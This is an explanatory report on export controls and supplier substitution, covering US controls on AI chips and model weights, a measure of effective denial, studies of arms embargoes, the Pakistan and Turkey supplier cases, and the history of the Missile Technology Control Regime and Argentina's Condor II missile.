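# Supplier substitution and the durability of export controls on AI chips and models

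## What is an export control, and what can a refused buyer do?

An export control is a government rule that forbids sellers from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without permission. Most controls cover either military items or dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a precision machine tool can cut parts for cars or for missiles. Governments use controls to keep particular buyers from getting a dangerous capability, to stay ahead of a rival, or to put pressure on another government.

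Export controls and attempts to evade them both go back centuries. In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of machinery for making woollen, silk, cotton and linen cloth. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes how several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to evade the bans to build up manufacturing at home. The United States now has an elaborate export control system of its own. It began in 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment, and the Export Control Act of 1949 made it a general peacetime policy.

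### How a control works

An export control begins with a list of controlled items. In the United States, the State Department keeps the list of munitions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of dual-use items. Each entry on the Commerce list has a classification number and a technical description, often with a performance threshold, so a control may cover only the faster versions of a product.

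The licence requirement then specifies which destinations, buyers or uses call for a permit. Some requirements depend on the country of delivery and others on the buyer. Since November 2023, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), sellers of advanced chips have needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even if its premises are in another country. American rules also apply to unlisted goods when the buyer intends to use them in a weapons programme.

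A licence requirement obliges the seller to ask for permission, which officials may grant or refuse. They decide under a licensing policy, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* sets out separately for each reason for control. Officials normally review applications to export chemicals and equipment that could serve a chemical weapons programme case by case, weighing the stated use, the buyer's record and the risk that the goods will end up somewhere else. If the same goods are bound for Russia or Belarus, officials apply a policy of denial, with narrow exceptions. A presumption of denial falls between these two policies, and means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review an application alongside Commerce, and a department that disagrees with the decision can appeal, ultimately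 to the president.

The last part of an export control is enforcement. Fergusson and colleagues counted 23 US field offices of BIS's enforcement arm in 2021, and export control officers in seven foreign countries. These officers and embassy staff check some buyers before a licence is issued and some shipments after delivery. Each violation can bring criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million. However, goods can change hands several times after they leave the United States, and American courts may not be able to reach the later sellers easily.

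### The chips and models under control

Export controls on AI work the same way and cover a chain of products. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers connect thousands of these chips and call their available processing power "compute". The chips sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, so manufacturers package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A fab is a factory that makes chips. The most demanding step in making them is lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area.

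*Regional stability*, a section of the US federal regulations in the eCFR, requires licences to send advanced chips, HBM and a range of chipmaking equipment to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The rules cover all three because a determined buyer who was refused only the chips would buy the tools to make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen an export control by changing only how licence applications are reviewed. Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of these applications to case-by-case review, but the chips stayed on the control list and still required a licence. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance, a measure of its peak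 arithmetic speed, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 meets both tests.

Under the new policy, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The recipient must screen remote users of the chips, since customers can rent compute over the internet without owning a processor. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. One stated purpose of the conditions is to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The policy therefore aims to preserve a lead,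 and a buyer can receive many chips without defeating that aim.

Models raise a different problem because a model is a file. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only access, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Once the weights have been downloaded, no licence requirement can recover them. A rival without the weights can still learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. The federal regulations still contain a worldwide licence requirement for certain model weights, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that introduced it.

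### One government or many

A government can impose an export control alone or with other states. In an embargo, several states refuse to arm a particular country or group. In a supplier regime, exporting states agree informally to control the same items.

In June 2026, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security goals, while sanctions single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour. They added that the line between the two has blurred. American chip controls are a good example, since they are legally export controls but treat China and a few other countries quite differently from everyone else.

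SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* counted 14 United Nations and 22 European Union arms embargoes in force during 2025. It also found clear evidence of arms reaching Libya and Yemen despite embargoes, which restrain only the sellers that choose to honour them.

Three supplier regimes matter most for the history of substitution:

- CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, restricted Western sales to the Communist countries from 1949 to 1994, and its consensus rule gave each of its members a veto over the others' exports.
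- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, now has 35 members, which apply a strong presumption of denial to rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, covers conventional arms (weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones) and dual-use goods, and leaves every licensing decision to the individual member.

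For a refused buyer, these regimes differ most in their rules on undercutting, in which one member sells a listed item that another has refused to sell. According to the MTCR, a member must consult before making such a sale, although the regime cannot verify compliance. Under Wassenaar, a member may make the sale and need only notify the others afterwards (Congressional Research Service, *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, 2006). The United States proposed a ban on undercutting at a 1999 meeting, but Russia and Ukraine reportedly blocked it.

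Bromley and Maletta describe how Russia, a member of both the MTCR and Wassenaar, has used their consensus rule to veto new entries on the control lists. Other states have responded by adopting some of the blocked controls, including those on semiconductor technology, under their own laws.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that unilateral U.S. controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective at keeping those items from buyers. The Act allows such controls but says the government should limit them to protecting specific national interests.

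### The buyer's options

A buyer who meets a refusal has roughly five courses open, and most buyers combine several.

A refused buyer can turn to another seller. Opponents of restraint in the arms trade have long relied on this possibility, and their argument supplies the title of *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. The paper argues that switching is harder than they suggest, because it depends on how many other producers exist, whether the buyer can pay, whether politics allows the sale, and whether the buyer's forces can convert to different equipment. Rifles are easy to replace because factories all over the world make similar ones. Advanced fighter aircraft are harder to replace because very few countries make them and a new type needs its own spare parts, training and maintenance. The buyer may also need its old supplier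 to keep its existing aircraft flying, and switching puts that support at risk. AI chips present a similar problem, because software written for one company's processors needs reworking before it runs well on another's.

A refused buyer can make the item at home. Domestic development is slow and takes engineers and money that the buyer could have used elsewhere, and the product often contains imported parts, which a seller can also refuse to supply. But it is the only option that can make later refusals pointless.

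Diversion means getting the controlled item itself by smuggling it, buying it in a resale the original seller did not approve, or using a front company to hide the real customer. The item is as good as one bought legally, at least when it arrives, but the buyer pays extra for the risk and cannot count on steady deliveries, warranty repairs or technical help.

The buyer can also get by with less by keeping old equipment in service, accepting a weaker version that falls below the control threshold, or redesigning its plans around what it has. This option is easy to overlook because it leaves no record of a new purchase.

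Finally, the buyer can give up its aim or change the conduct that led to the refusal. This is the best result for a control meant to stop the spread of a weapon, and some states have abandoned missile programmes that the MTCR obstructed. The Stimson Center suggests that the breadth of a refusal affects the buyer's choice. A narrow suspension seldom gives a buyer enough reason to switch suppliers, whereas a full embargo may leave a buyer that will not change its behaviour with no other option.

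### Effective denial

The number of units a buyer obtained is a poor guide to what the refusal achieved. The definition of foreign availability in American regulations, the existence of a comparable item outside the control, reflects this. Under the eCFR's *Title 15*, an item counts as available to a country only if the country makes it or can get it from a third country, in sufficient quantity and at comparable quality. Comparable quality covers function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. For a country targeted by the controls, sufficient quantity means enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add little.

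That legal test gives a yes or a no. A share is more useful for comparing cases, and effective denial supplies one. It is the fraction of the wanted capability that the buyer still lacks after it has tried every channel:

D = 1 − (Σ qᵢ xᵢ) / X

X is the quantity the buyer wanted, xᵢ is the quantity it got through channel i, and qᵢ is the quality of those units relative to the refused item, where 1 means equal quality and 0.5 means half as good. Σ means the sum over all channels.

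Suppose a buyer wants 100 units and its supplier refuses.

| Channel | Units obtained | Relative quality | Worth in refused units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another seller | 40 | 0.7 | 28 |
| Smuggling | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Home production | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | | 48 |

The buyer has 70 units, but they are worth only 48 of the ones it wanted, so D is 52 per cent and the refusal still deprives it of slightly more than half the capability.

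The same calculation shows roughly where further effort would help most. If officials stopped all the smuggling and nothing else changed, D would rise to 62 per cent. If they persuaded the other seller to join the refusal, it would rise to 80 per cent. This arithmetic supports the case for coordination. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) reports Congress's view that when allies refuse too, the buyer has fewer alternatives and American exporters lose less ground to foreign competitors. The estimates are optimistic, though, because a buyer who loses one channel will usually push harder on the rest.

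D depends heavily on the quality weights, which are judgments. If the other seller's product were weighted 0.9 instead of 0.7, D in the example would fall to 44 per cent. The formula also assumes that many poor units can replace fewer good ones. This is partly true for computing, since a buyer can link more of the slower chips and pay for the extra electricity and cabling. It is false for missiles, because two missiles that fly 150 kilometres cannot replace one that flies 300. Where a use requires a minimum performance, q should be zero for any product that falls below it.

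X is also hard to measure. Nobody outside the buyer's government may know how much the buyer wanted, and the buyer may want less once the price rises. If it gives up its aim altogether, X measured afterwards is zero, so the formula breaks down just when the control has succeeded most. X is therefore best set at the amount the buyer wanted before the refusal.

### Four questions in one

Judging whether a control holds means looking at quantity, quality, lag and cost. Quantity is how many units the buyer obtained, and quality is how good they were. D combines the two, but only for a single date. Lag is the time between the seller's side having a capability and the refused buyer having an equal one. Cost includes both what the buyer pays for substitutes and what the refusing country gives up by not selling.

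The verdict on a control can change over time. Suppose that five years later the buyer in the example makes 60 units a year at home, at quality 0.8, and still wants 100 a year, while the other channels have not changed. Its supply is now worth 86 units, and D has dropped from 52 per cent to 14. Someone who wanted the buyer never to have the capability would call this a failure, but a government that wanted a head start has had five years in which the buyer was short of about half of what it wanted. If the refused item has improved in the meantime, the quality weights need to be lowered again, because a home-made unit that matches the original model may be well behind the current one.

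A control that denies buyers a great deal may still not be worth its cost if lost sales weaken the industry whose lead it was meant to protect. The 2018 act requires the government to weigh the economic effect before it imposes a control and to keep reviewing the effect on American leadership. In 1969 testimony to Congress, quoted by Fergusson and colleagues, companies complained that officials would refuse a sale because the American product was better than its foreign rivals, even though that advantage was why the customer had come to an American company. They said that a company made to wait until its rivals caught up would find the market closed. A large quality gap therefore makes a refusal both effective and expensive.

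Which question matters most depends on what the control is for. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies review of American controls at the end of the Cold War, noted that controls that were a sensible way to slow improvements in Soviet weapons could be useless and needlessly burdensome against chemical weapons, which involve many more countries and much simpler technology. For nuclear-capable missiles, what matters is almost entirely how many the buyer gets, and even a few crude ones may be enough for a government that only wants to threaten a neighbour's capital. For fighter aircraft or AI chips, the refusing side may care more about lag, and may accept the buyer having plenty of the previous generation. The same 70 units could therefore mean failure for a control on missiles and a reasonable result for one on aircraft or chips.

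## How often do buyers of conventional arms switch suppliers?

Nobody has worked out how often a refused buyer of conventional arms finds another foreign seller. Calculating that rate would require a count of all refusals, and most leave no record. A government that expects a US refusal may never ask, and others drop their requests after private talks between officials. SIPRI's public database of arms transfers lists orders and deliveries, so it omits sales that fell through before anyone signed an order.

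Embargoes are easier to study because governments announce them, but the states under embargo are not typical arms buyers. Most are at war or have repressive governments, and many are poor and have few allies, so their responses are not a reliable guide to how a rich, well-connected buyer would react to an ally's refusal. Researchers who study embargoes also measure how far the target's recorded imports fell, which is slightly different from measuring switching. If imports hold steady, the target may have found a new seller, or the old one may have ignored the embargo.

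### How much embargoes cut imports

*Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?* (Klomp 2025) is a meta-analysis of more than 150 estimates from earlier studies. On average, embargoes had a small but statistically significant effect in reducing arms transfers to their targets, though the estimates varied widely. Comprehensive, mandatory embargoes by many senders cut deliveries of major weapons substantially, especially in the first year. The effect may be strongest then because targets need time to find other sellers, or because senders comply less strictly in later years.

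*Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska 2008) examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005 and found a notable effect on the target's import pattern in about 30 per cent of them. Embargoes were more effective when several states imposed them rather than one, when participation was wider, and when enforcement was stronger. The other 70 per cent is not a switching rate, since some of those targets may have been buying few arms to begin with, and others may have kept their old suppliers.

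*Stopping the legal flow of weapons* (Erickson 2013) compares arms exports with and without embargoes from 1981 to 2004 and finds that sellers who declare embargoes mostly comply with them. The data cover 22 leading suppliers and 189 possible buyers, with one observation for each pair in each year. An embargo lowered the chance that a pair traded small arms in a given year by 6.4 percentage points, compared with a rate of about a third for pairs without an embargo. Embargoes also reduced transfers of major weapons. Full embargoes reduced small arms transfers only from about 1995. The study covers only legal exports by major suppliers, so it would not show whether an embargoed buyer turned to a smuggler or a minor producer.

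An arms embargo can be violated every year and still leave its target with far fewer weapons than it wanted. Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes* describes systematic violations of all 13 United Nations embargoes of the preceding decade, but these violations show only that some weapons got through.

*Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons* (Baronchelli, Caruso and Ricciuti, 2021) estimates that small-arms imports were 33 per cent lower than predicted when the buyer was under embargo. They were 37 per cent lower under European Union embargoes, while the effect of UN embargoes was not statistically significant. The predictions come from a gravity model, which estimates the trade between two countries from things like their wealth, military spending and trade agreements. The model was fitted to 79,245 observations from customs records, covering trade between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017.

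Baronchelli and colleagues conclude that UN embargoes are ineffective, but their data do not show that these embargoes achieve nothing. Their central estimate for UN embargoes is a fall of about 21 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of 44 per cent to a rise of 10 per cent. This overlaps with the margin for EU embargoes, which runs from a fall of 19 per cent to a fall of 51 per cent. For military small arms alone, excluding sporting guns, UN embargoes were associated with a 27 per cent fall, significant only at a looser standard. UN embargoes may well be weaker than EU ones, and the paper plausibly attributes this to the EU being a smaller and more uniform group that can discipline its members.

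A fall of one third would mean effective denial of about 33 per cent if the target's demand matched the model's prediction, it received no unrecorded imports, and its substitutes were as good as the goods it lost. Smuggling would lower the true figure, while poorer substitutes, or a war that raised demand by more than the model allows for, would increase it. In the same data, a civil war at home raised a country's small arms imports by about 20 per cent.

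### Leakage through neighbouring states

An embargoed government can also get arms through a neighbouring country that buys them legally and sends them across the border. Researchers can't observe these transfers, so they check whether neighbours import more than usual. Predictive Heuristics' *Friends and Neighbors in the Arms Trade* (2014), using Erickson's embargo data, found that neighbours' imports rose and suggested resale as the likely reason. Bove and Böhmelt's *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes* (2021) tested this more carefully and found a large rise. Baronchelli and colleagues found no rise.

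| | Bove and Böhmelt | Baronchelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Major weapons, such as aircraft, armoured vehicles and ships | Small arms and light weapons |
| Years | 1960–2018 | 1990–2017 |
| Measure | SIPRI's index of military value | Dollar value in customs records |
| Comparison | Neighbours of a country at war and under embargo, against neighbours of a country at war without one | All importers, by number of neighbours under embargo |
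| Neighbours' imports | Up by more than 70 per cent | No detectable change |

The gap is too large to be noise. The margin of error on the small arms estimate is narrow, from a fall of roughly 6 per cent to a rise of 7 per cent for each embargoed neighbour. When only UN embargoes are counted, neighbours' imports fell by about a tenth.

The difference between tanks and rifles explains less of the gap between the two results than it seems to. Bove and Böhmelt repeated their analysis with a count of small arms deals and report that the pattern held. It would also be strange if smugglers moved armoured vehicles across borders but not rifles, which are far easier to hide. More probably, some of the rise in heavy weapons comes from neighbours arming themselves, or from exporters who lost one customer and sought buyers in neighbouring countries. Bove and Böhmelt found that neighbours of embargoed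 states did not get into more wars with other states, but a government can buy tanks out of fear without ever using them.

Bove and Böhmelt's strongest evidence for diversion is that individual exporters tended to sell less to the embargoed state and more to its neighbour. The rise was smaller where the neighbour had a high international standing, and so more to lose from a scandal. Both results fit smuggling, but an exporter with unsold stock would behave in much the same way, and Bove and Böhmelt say they have no direct evidence of arms crossing the border.

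The way imports were measured is another reason for caution about the 70 per cent. On the logarithmic scale used, a year without imports scores 0 and a typical year scores about 18. Moving just three country-years in a hundred from no imports to typical imports would produce an estimate of that size, so it may partly reflect a few neighbours buying something where they would otherwise have bought nothing.

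Individual cases are stronger evidence that leakage happens. In 2005 the UN accused Rwanda and Uganda of routinely breaking the embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and both denied it. In a 2024 study, SWP, a research institute in Berlin, described smuggling and irregular supplies as a common problem across the four active UN embargoes it examined. Neighbours clearly pass weapons on in some wars, but how much of a typical embargo they undo is still an open question that neither set of trade figures can settle.

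### Changes of supplier in ordinary times

Most arms buyers are never under embargo. Johnson (2020), in *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship*, came closest to studying switching itself among buyers in general. The study used logistic regressions on data from 1955 to 2007 to estimate how various factors alter the probability that a country changes its supplier of a type of major weapon.

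The usual theory is that a country heavily dependent on one seller will want other suppliers, because the seller can use the dependence to make demands. Johnson countered that sellers have a reason to hold back, since those that demand too much lose customers, and that dependence may be a sign of good relations between the two governments. The regressions did not clearly support either view, because the effect of dependence varied with the kind of exporter and the kind of weapon. For self-propelled guns and support helicopters, dependence made no real difference to the chance of switching suppliers. Johnson had no data on spare parts and ammunition, although a supplier's hold on its customer often comes from providing them.

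*Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) examined arms orders from 1950 to 2022 and found that a change of leader did not make a buyer less likely to order again from countries that had recently filled its orders for major weapons. This held even though new leaders often leave alliances and change trading partners, and foreign suppliers cannot be sure what they will do with the weapons. In the most demanding version of the test, a change in the whole ruling coalition lowered the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, but this effect disappeared in other versions. The results were much the same for dictatorships and for each buyer's largest suppliers.

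Mehrl's regressions concern political upheaval, so they don't show what happens when a supplier refuses to sell. They do show how durable supplier relationships are. Mehrl's own example, Myanmar, is more mixed. After seizing power in 2021, the army managed with suppliers it already had. Russia, China and Singapore kept supplying weapons, as did India and Thailand on a smaller scale. Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea and Vietnam had all sold to Myanmar in the five years before the coup but do not appear in later records.

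### Why switching is costly

In *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988), Christian Catrina set out what makes a buyer depend on its seller. The Stimson Center borrows the list, which comes down to five things:

- The threat the buyer faces. A country that expects a war soon can least afford the months or years in which its forces retrain and its old equipment runs short of parts.
- Self-sufficiency, meaning how much the buyer can make at home and how fast it could make more.
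- Diversification. A buyer with several sellers loses less when one of them refuses, but it pays for this every year in separate training, stores and workshops.
- Alternative sellers, who are harder to find if the buyer is diplomatically isolated or will not deal with ideological opponents.
- Spare parts, training and upkeep, including whether a new weapon will work alongside the ones the buyer keeps.

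Of these obstacles, training is the easiest to underrate. Egyptian crews needed six months of training before they could run the SA-3 air defence missiles that the Soviet Union, already Egypt's supplier, sent them during the War of Attrition with Israel. American aid can also discourage switching. A country that buys American weapons with that aid usually has to spend its own money if it buys elsewhere, so a non-American weapon with a lower price may still cost it more.

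A security threat makes it dangerous for a buyer to switch suppliers suddenly, but it also gives the buyer reason to line up other sellers in advance. Jenkins (2019), in *Arming Strategies and State Behavior*, describes this as a choice between autonomy and effectiveness. A military that buys everything from one country gets weapons that work together and a steady flow of parts, but it also gives its supplier a veto. Spreading purchases weakens that veto but makes the force less effective. Jenkins built a measure of how widely states spread their arms imports and found that those with good reason to fear a threat spread them more. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, also starts from the observation that a cut in supplies hurts most when one or two sellers provide most of a country's weapons, and reasons that this dependence should make the country more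 cautious abroad.

This suggests that the buyers best able to withstand a supplier's refusal to sell are those that paid for a second supplier years earlier, as Pakistan did and Turkey mostly did not.

### Pakistan

The United States began arming Pakistan soon after the country was founded in 1947 and has repeatedly stopped, most notably after military coups and revelations about Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Sales resumed when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, after the Soviet invasion and again after the attacks of September 2001.

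During the cuts Pakistan quickly found a substitute by buying more from China, which has been its largest supplier since the 1960s and has provided more than 40 per cent of its arms imports. However, according to the Stimson Center, Chinese deliveries during the Cold War were largely small arms and other less advanced equipment. The Soviet Union was the only other seller with equipment as advanced as America's, but Pakistan bought almost nothing from it because changing sides in the Cold War was too big a step.

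Pakistan first got F-16 fighters under President Reagan, but in the early 1990s the United States imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme and held back further F-16s it had ordered. China had nothing equal to sell. Pakistan kept flying the F-16s it had and made narrow concessions to Washington to keep getting parts and support. About 15 years after the sanctions began, the George W. Bush administration announced a $5.1 billion package that included 36 more F-16s and upgrades for the old ones, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Pakistan to receive 36 F-16 fighter jets* records. Pakistan would be unlikely to have come back for the same aircraft after so long if it had had a ready alternative.

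China's offer has improved since then. China and Pakistan produce a fighter together, the JF-17. In June 2025, weeks after a short war with India, Pakistan's government disclosed in a social media post, which it later withdrew, that China had offered it 40 J-35 stealth fighters along with radar aircraft and missile defences. Quwa, a website that covers Pakistan's armed forces, reports in *How the West Handed Pakistan’s Air Power Bid to China* that Pakistan planned to replace its F-16s with the J-35s. The United States will not sell Pakistan its F-35 stealth fighter, and Europe has none to sell, so Quwa describes China as the only accessible supplier.

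China's offer of J-35s has not yet given Pakistan a squadron. According to reports in mid-2025, the first four to twelve aircraft would arrive as early as 2026, but the J-35A was then still in early production for China's own air force. The Defense Post reported in 2026 that the aircraft had not officially entered service. Sceptics doubt that Beijing will export one of its best fighters before its own squadrons have enough. *Sino-Pak Strategic Partnership and the Questions of J-35 Sales to Pakistan*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that they overlook three decades of joint production, which make the sale look like a natural next step. Pakistan has also kept the United States as a supplier. In December 2025 the Pentagon notified Congress of a $686 million package to upgrade and support Pakistan's F-16s.

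### Turkey

Turkey, a NATO member, built its forces around the alliance's equipment, with the United States as its largest supplier. Like Pakistan, it has had its supply interrupted. Congress imposed an arms embargo in 1975 after Turkish forces occupied part of Cyprus, and it lasted until 1978. The embargo prompted Turkey to start its own arms industry. Later disputes, many of them over the Kurds, led to further restrictions.

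When American deliveries fell, Turkey bought overwhelmingly from other NATO countries. This worked as long as those countries were willing to sell. In 2019, after Turkish operations against Kurdish groups in northern Syria, several EU governments suspended arms sales to Turkey, leaving it with fewer easy substitutes.

In its best-known change of supplier, Turkey announced a deal for Russia's S-400 air defence missiles in 2017 and took the first delivery in July 2019, over American objections. The United States then removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, for which Turkish companies had been making parts. The S-400 can keep hostile aircraft out of Turkish airspace, but as Jenkins points out, it cannot enter an enemy's airspace unseen and strike, as the F-35 can. The S-400 therefore has a quality weight of zero as a substitute for the F-35, and effective denial of stealth fighters was close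 to total.

Turkey's conduct after buying the Russian S-400 suggests that it was not walking away from its Western suppliers, although people often cite this purchase by a NATO member as proof that allies will. Turkey left the S-400 inactive because it feared further sanctions and the loss of Western aircraft sales, and it pressed Washington for F-16s. It also threatened to buy Russian Su-35 fighters, which many observers saw as a bargaining tactic. Turkey was the largest foreign operator of the F-16 and had invested heavily in making and maintaining it, so even a European replacement would have meant rebuilding its supply and repair system.

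After years of bargaining, the State Department approved the sale of 40 new F-16s to Turkey in January 2024, as soon as Turkey had ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. In October 2025 Turkey signed a contract with Britain for 20 Typhoon fighters. This was a serious case of supplier substitution, since the Typhoon is an advanced aircraft. But the new seller was another NATO member, the Typhoon is not a stealth fighter, and the contract came six years after Turkey lost its place in the F-35 programme.

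### "If we don't sell, someone else will"

The old argument that refusing a sale fails if even one other seller is willing has more merit than its critics sometimes allow. Klomp's strong results are for mandatory embargoes by many senders, whereas in ordinary diplomacy a single government usually refuses on its own. China never left Pakistan without arms, and several buyers that Washington long refused to sell armed drones turned to Chinese makers. Even if the replacement is a poor one, the refusing country loses the order, the years of maintenance work that follow, and some of its contact with the buyer's officers.

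The argument that someone else will make the sale is also stronger for simple weapons and for buyers that already have a second supplier. In Myanmar and Pakistan, that supplier was a government that had been selling to them for years. An official deciding whether to refuse a sale could learn a good deal by looking up who else has filled the buyer's recent orders.

As a general rule, though, the claim that another seller will fill the gap is false. Embargoes reduce their targets' recorded imports, even of small arms, which are the easiest weapons to replace but still fall by about a third. Pakistan waited some 15 years for more F-16s, and Turkey has not flown Su-35s. In each case another seller was willing to sell something, but the buyer could not get what it had asked for, either for a long time or at all.

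The Stimson Center notes that American officials defend arms sales partly by saying they bring influence over the buyer, but there would be no such influence if the buyer could easily replace American weapons. A defender of the sales could answer that this influence works only while Washington doesn't use it, because each cut-off teaches the buyer to find a second source. Pakistan's history gives that answer some support, because repeated suspensions, along with Washington's growing arms trade with India, pushed it towards China. Turkey's gives it less, since the United States remained its main supplier through decades of quarrels. Neither country changed its policies much in return for American weapons, so the influence officials fear losing may have been small.

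The claim is strongest on timing. When the United States refused to sell Pakistan advanced fighters in the early 1990s, Pakistan's alternatives were clearly inferior. By 2025 China was offering it a stealth aircraft, a type the United States would not sell it. The American refusal could lose much of its effect without any weakening of policy, because China had caught up.

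## Whom did the missile regime stop, and who sold to the rest?

When the United States withheld F-16s from Pakistan in the 1990s, no agreement stopped other countries from selling Pakistan other fighters. Missiles are the main case in which suppliers agreed to refuse sales together. Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which covers both rockets and large drones. Most countries still have no long-range missiles, but Chinese armed drones reached more than a dozen countries in about ten years.

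### What the members promised

The members keep a common list in two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, their main components (such as engines and guidance sets), and the factories that make them. Category II covers smaller parts, propellants and dual-use equipment, along with rockets and drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a lighter load.

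The MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for Category I sales, whatever the buyer's purpose. A member may make an exception on "rare occasions", after getting binding assurances from the buyer's government, but it may never sell a factory for making Category I items. Members have more freedom over Category II, unless they judge that the buyer wants the item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

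*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, on how the regime's two thresholds were chosen. A fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely. In *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, published in Arms Control Today, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu considers the 500-kilogram figure cautious because a country's first nuclear weapon would probably weigh closer to 1,000 kilograms.

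The regime has never covered piloted aircraft, although many can carry a nuclear bomb. According to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), an American official explained when the regime began that countries had traded military aircraft for decades, that the trade was worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and that there was no feasible way to control it as tightly as missiles. Chinese officials later called this a double standard, because China exported missiles while the United States and its allies exported aircraft.

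A member that breaks the rules faces no penalty from the regime. Each government decides on its own sales, and the MTCR has no inspectors and no permanent staff. Even the rule against undercutting depends on members telling each other which sales they have refused. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, American government auditors found in 2002 that 65 per cent of members were not reporting refusals on time.

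Most existing penalties are American. In November 1990 Congress passed a law requiring sanctions on companies, American or foreign, that took part in trade the MTCR prohibits. The George H. W. Bush administration opposed the law because it wanted to keep its diplomatic options open, but then used it to get promises of restraint from Israel, China and Russia.

### Members and outsiders

The first new members were mostly Western democracies. The Bush administration wanted every European Community state to join before the Community removed its internal trade barriers at the end of 1992, because a buyer could otherwise have moved controlled parts out through a state outside the regime.

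Several countries that the regime had once targeted then joined it, Argentina in 1993 and Brazil, Russia and South Africa in 1995. The United States usually asked applicants to give up their Category I missiles, but it made exceptions for Russia and later India, which joined in 2016. Ukraine joined in 1998 but reserved the right to make missiles.

From 1993 the United States would also consider selling new members space-launch technology for peaceful programmes, as a reward for joining. Rockets that launch satellites are almost the same as those that carry warheads, and critics warned that the regime was turning into a "missile supermarket".

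China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but has never become a member, because members doubt that it enforces its own controls. Israel also promised to follow them without becoming a member. North Korea, Iran, Pakistan and Syria stayed out, and so did Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), two of the wealthiest buyers.

### How Condor II ended

Defenders of the regime often cite Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq began developing together in the 1980s. The project arose partly because France embargoed arms sales to Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. The embargo left Argentine forces with five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole conflict, and afterwards the air force wanted a missile that could hit the islands from the mainland.

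Much of the Condor II missile project came from abroad, according to a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The missile was to carry 500 kilograms for more than 1,000 kilometres. Iraq agreed to pay more than $3 billion, just over three-quarters of the cost, and Egypt acted as go-between. Argentina hosted the work and brought in the European suppliers it had used for a smaller rocket. More than 150 West European engineers and 20 firms took part. American intelligence concluded in 1988 that the aim was to supply Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each.

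By 1990 Argentina had built five prototypes, but the project was short of money and the missile's guidance system did not work properly. Iraq had stopped paying in 1989, after its long war with Iran and a fall in oil prices. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry, cited by NTI, estimated that finishing without the partners would have cost Argentina at least $6.6 billion. Argentina was then behind on its foreign debt, and prices were rising by 40 per cent a month.

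The United States also worked directly against the project. In 1988 American prosecutors charged an Egyptian-born scientist, Abdelkader Helmy, with conspiring to export missile materials for it, including a heat-resistant carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed his defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. That September President Carlos Menem of Argentina visited Washington, where officials told him his country would lose American credit unless it stopped the programme. Menem ended it in 1990, over the air force's objections.

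Bowen attributes the Condor II's cancellation largely to the MTCR members' embargo on technology and to American diplomacy. The evidence for the diplomacy is stronger. In the winter of 1987–88, months after the regime began, it emerged that companies in several member states were still supplying the missile project. Firms in Switzerland and Sweden, which had not yet joined, supplied it too. Italy and West Germany tightened their controls only after the scandal and American pressure.

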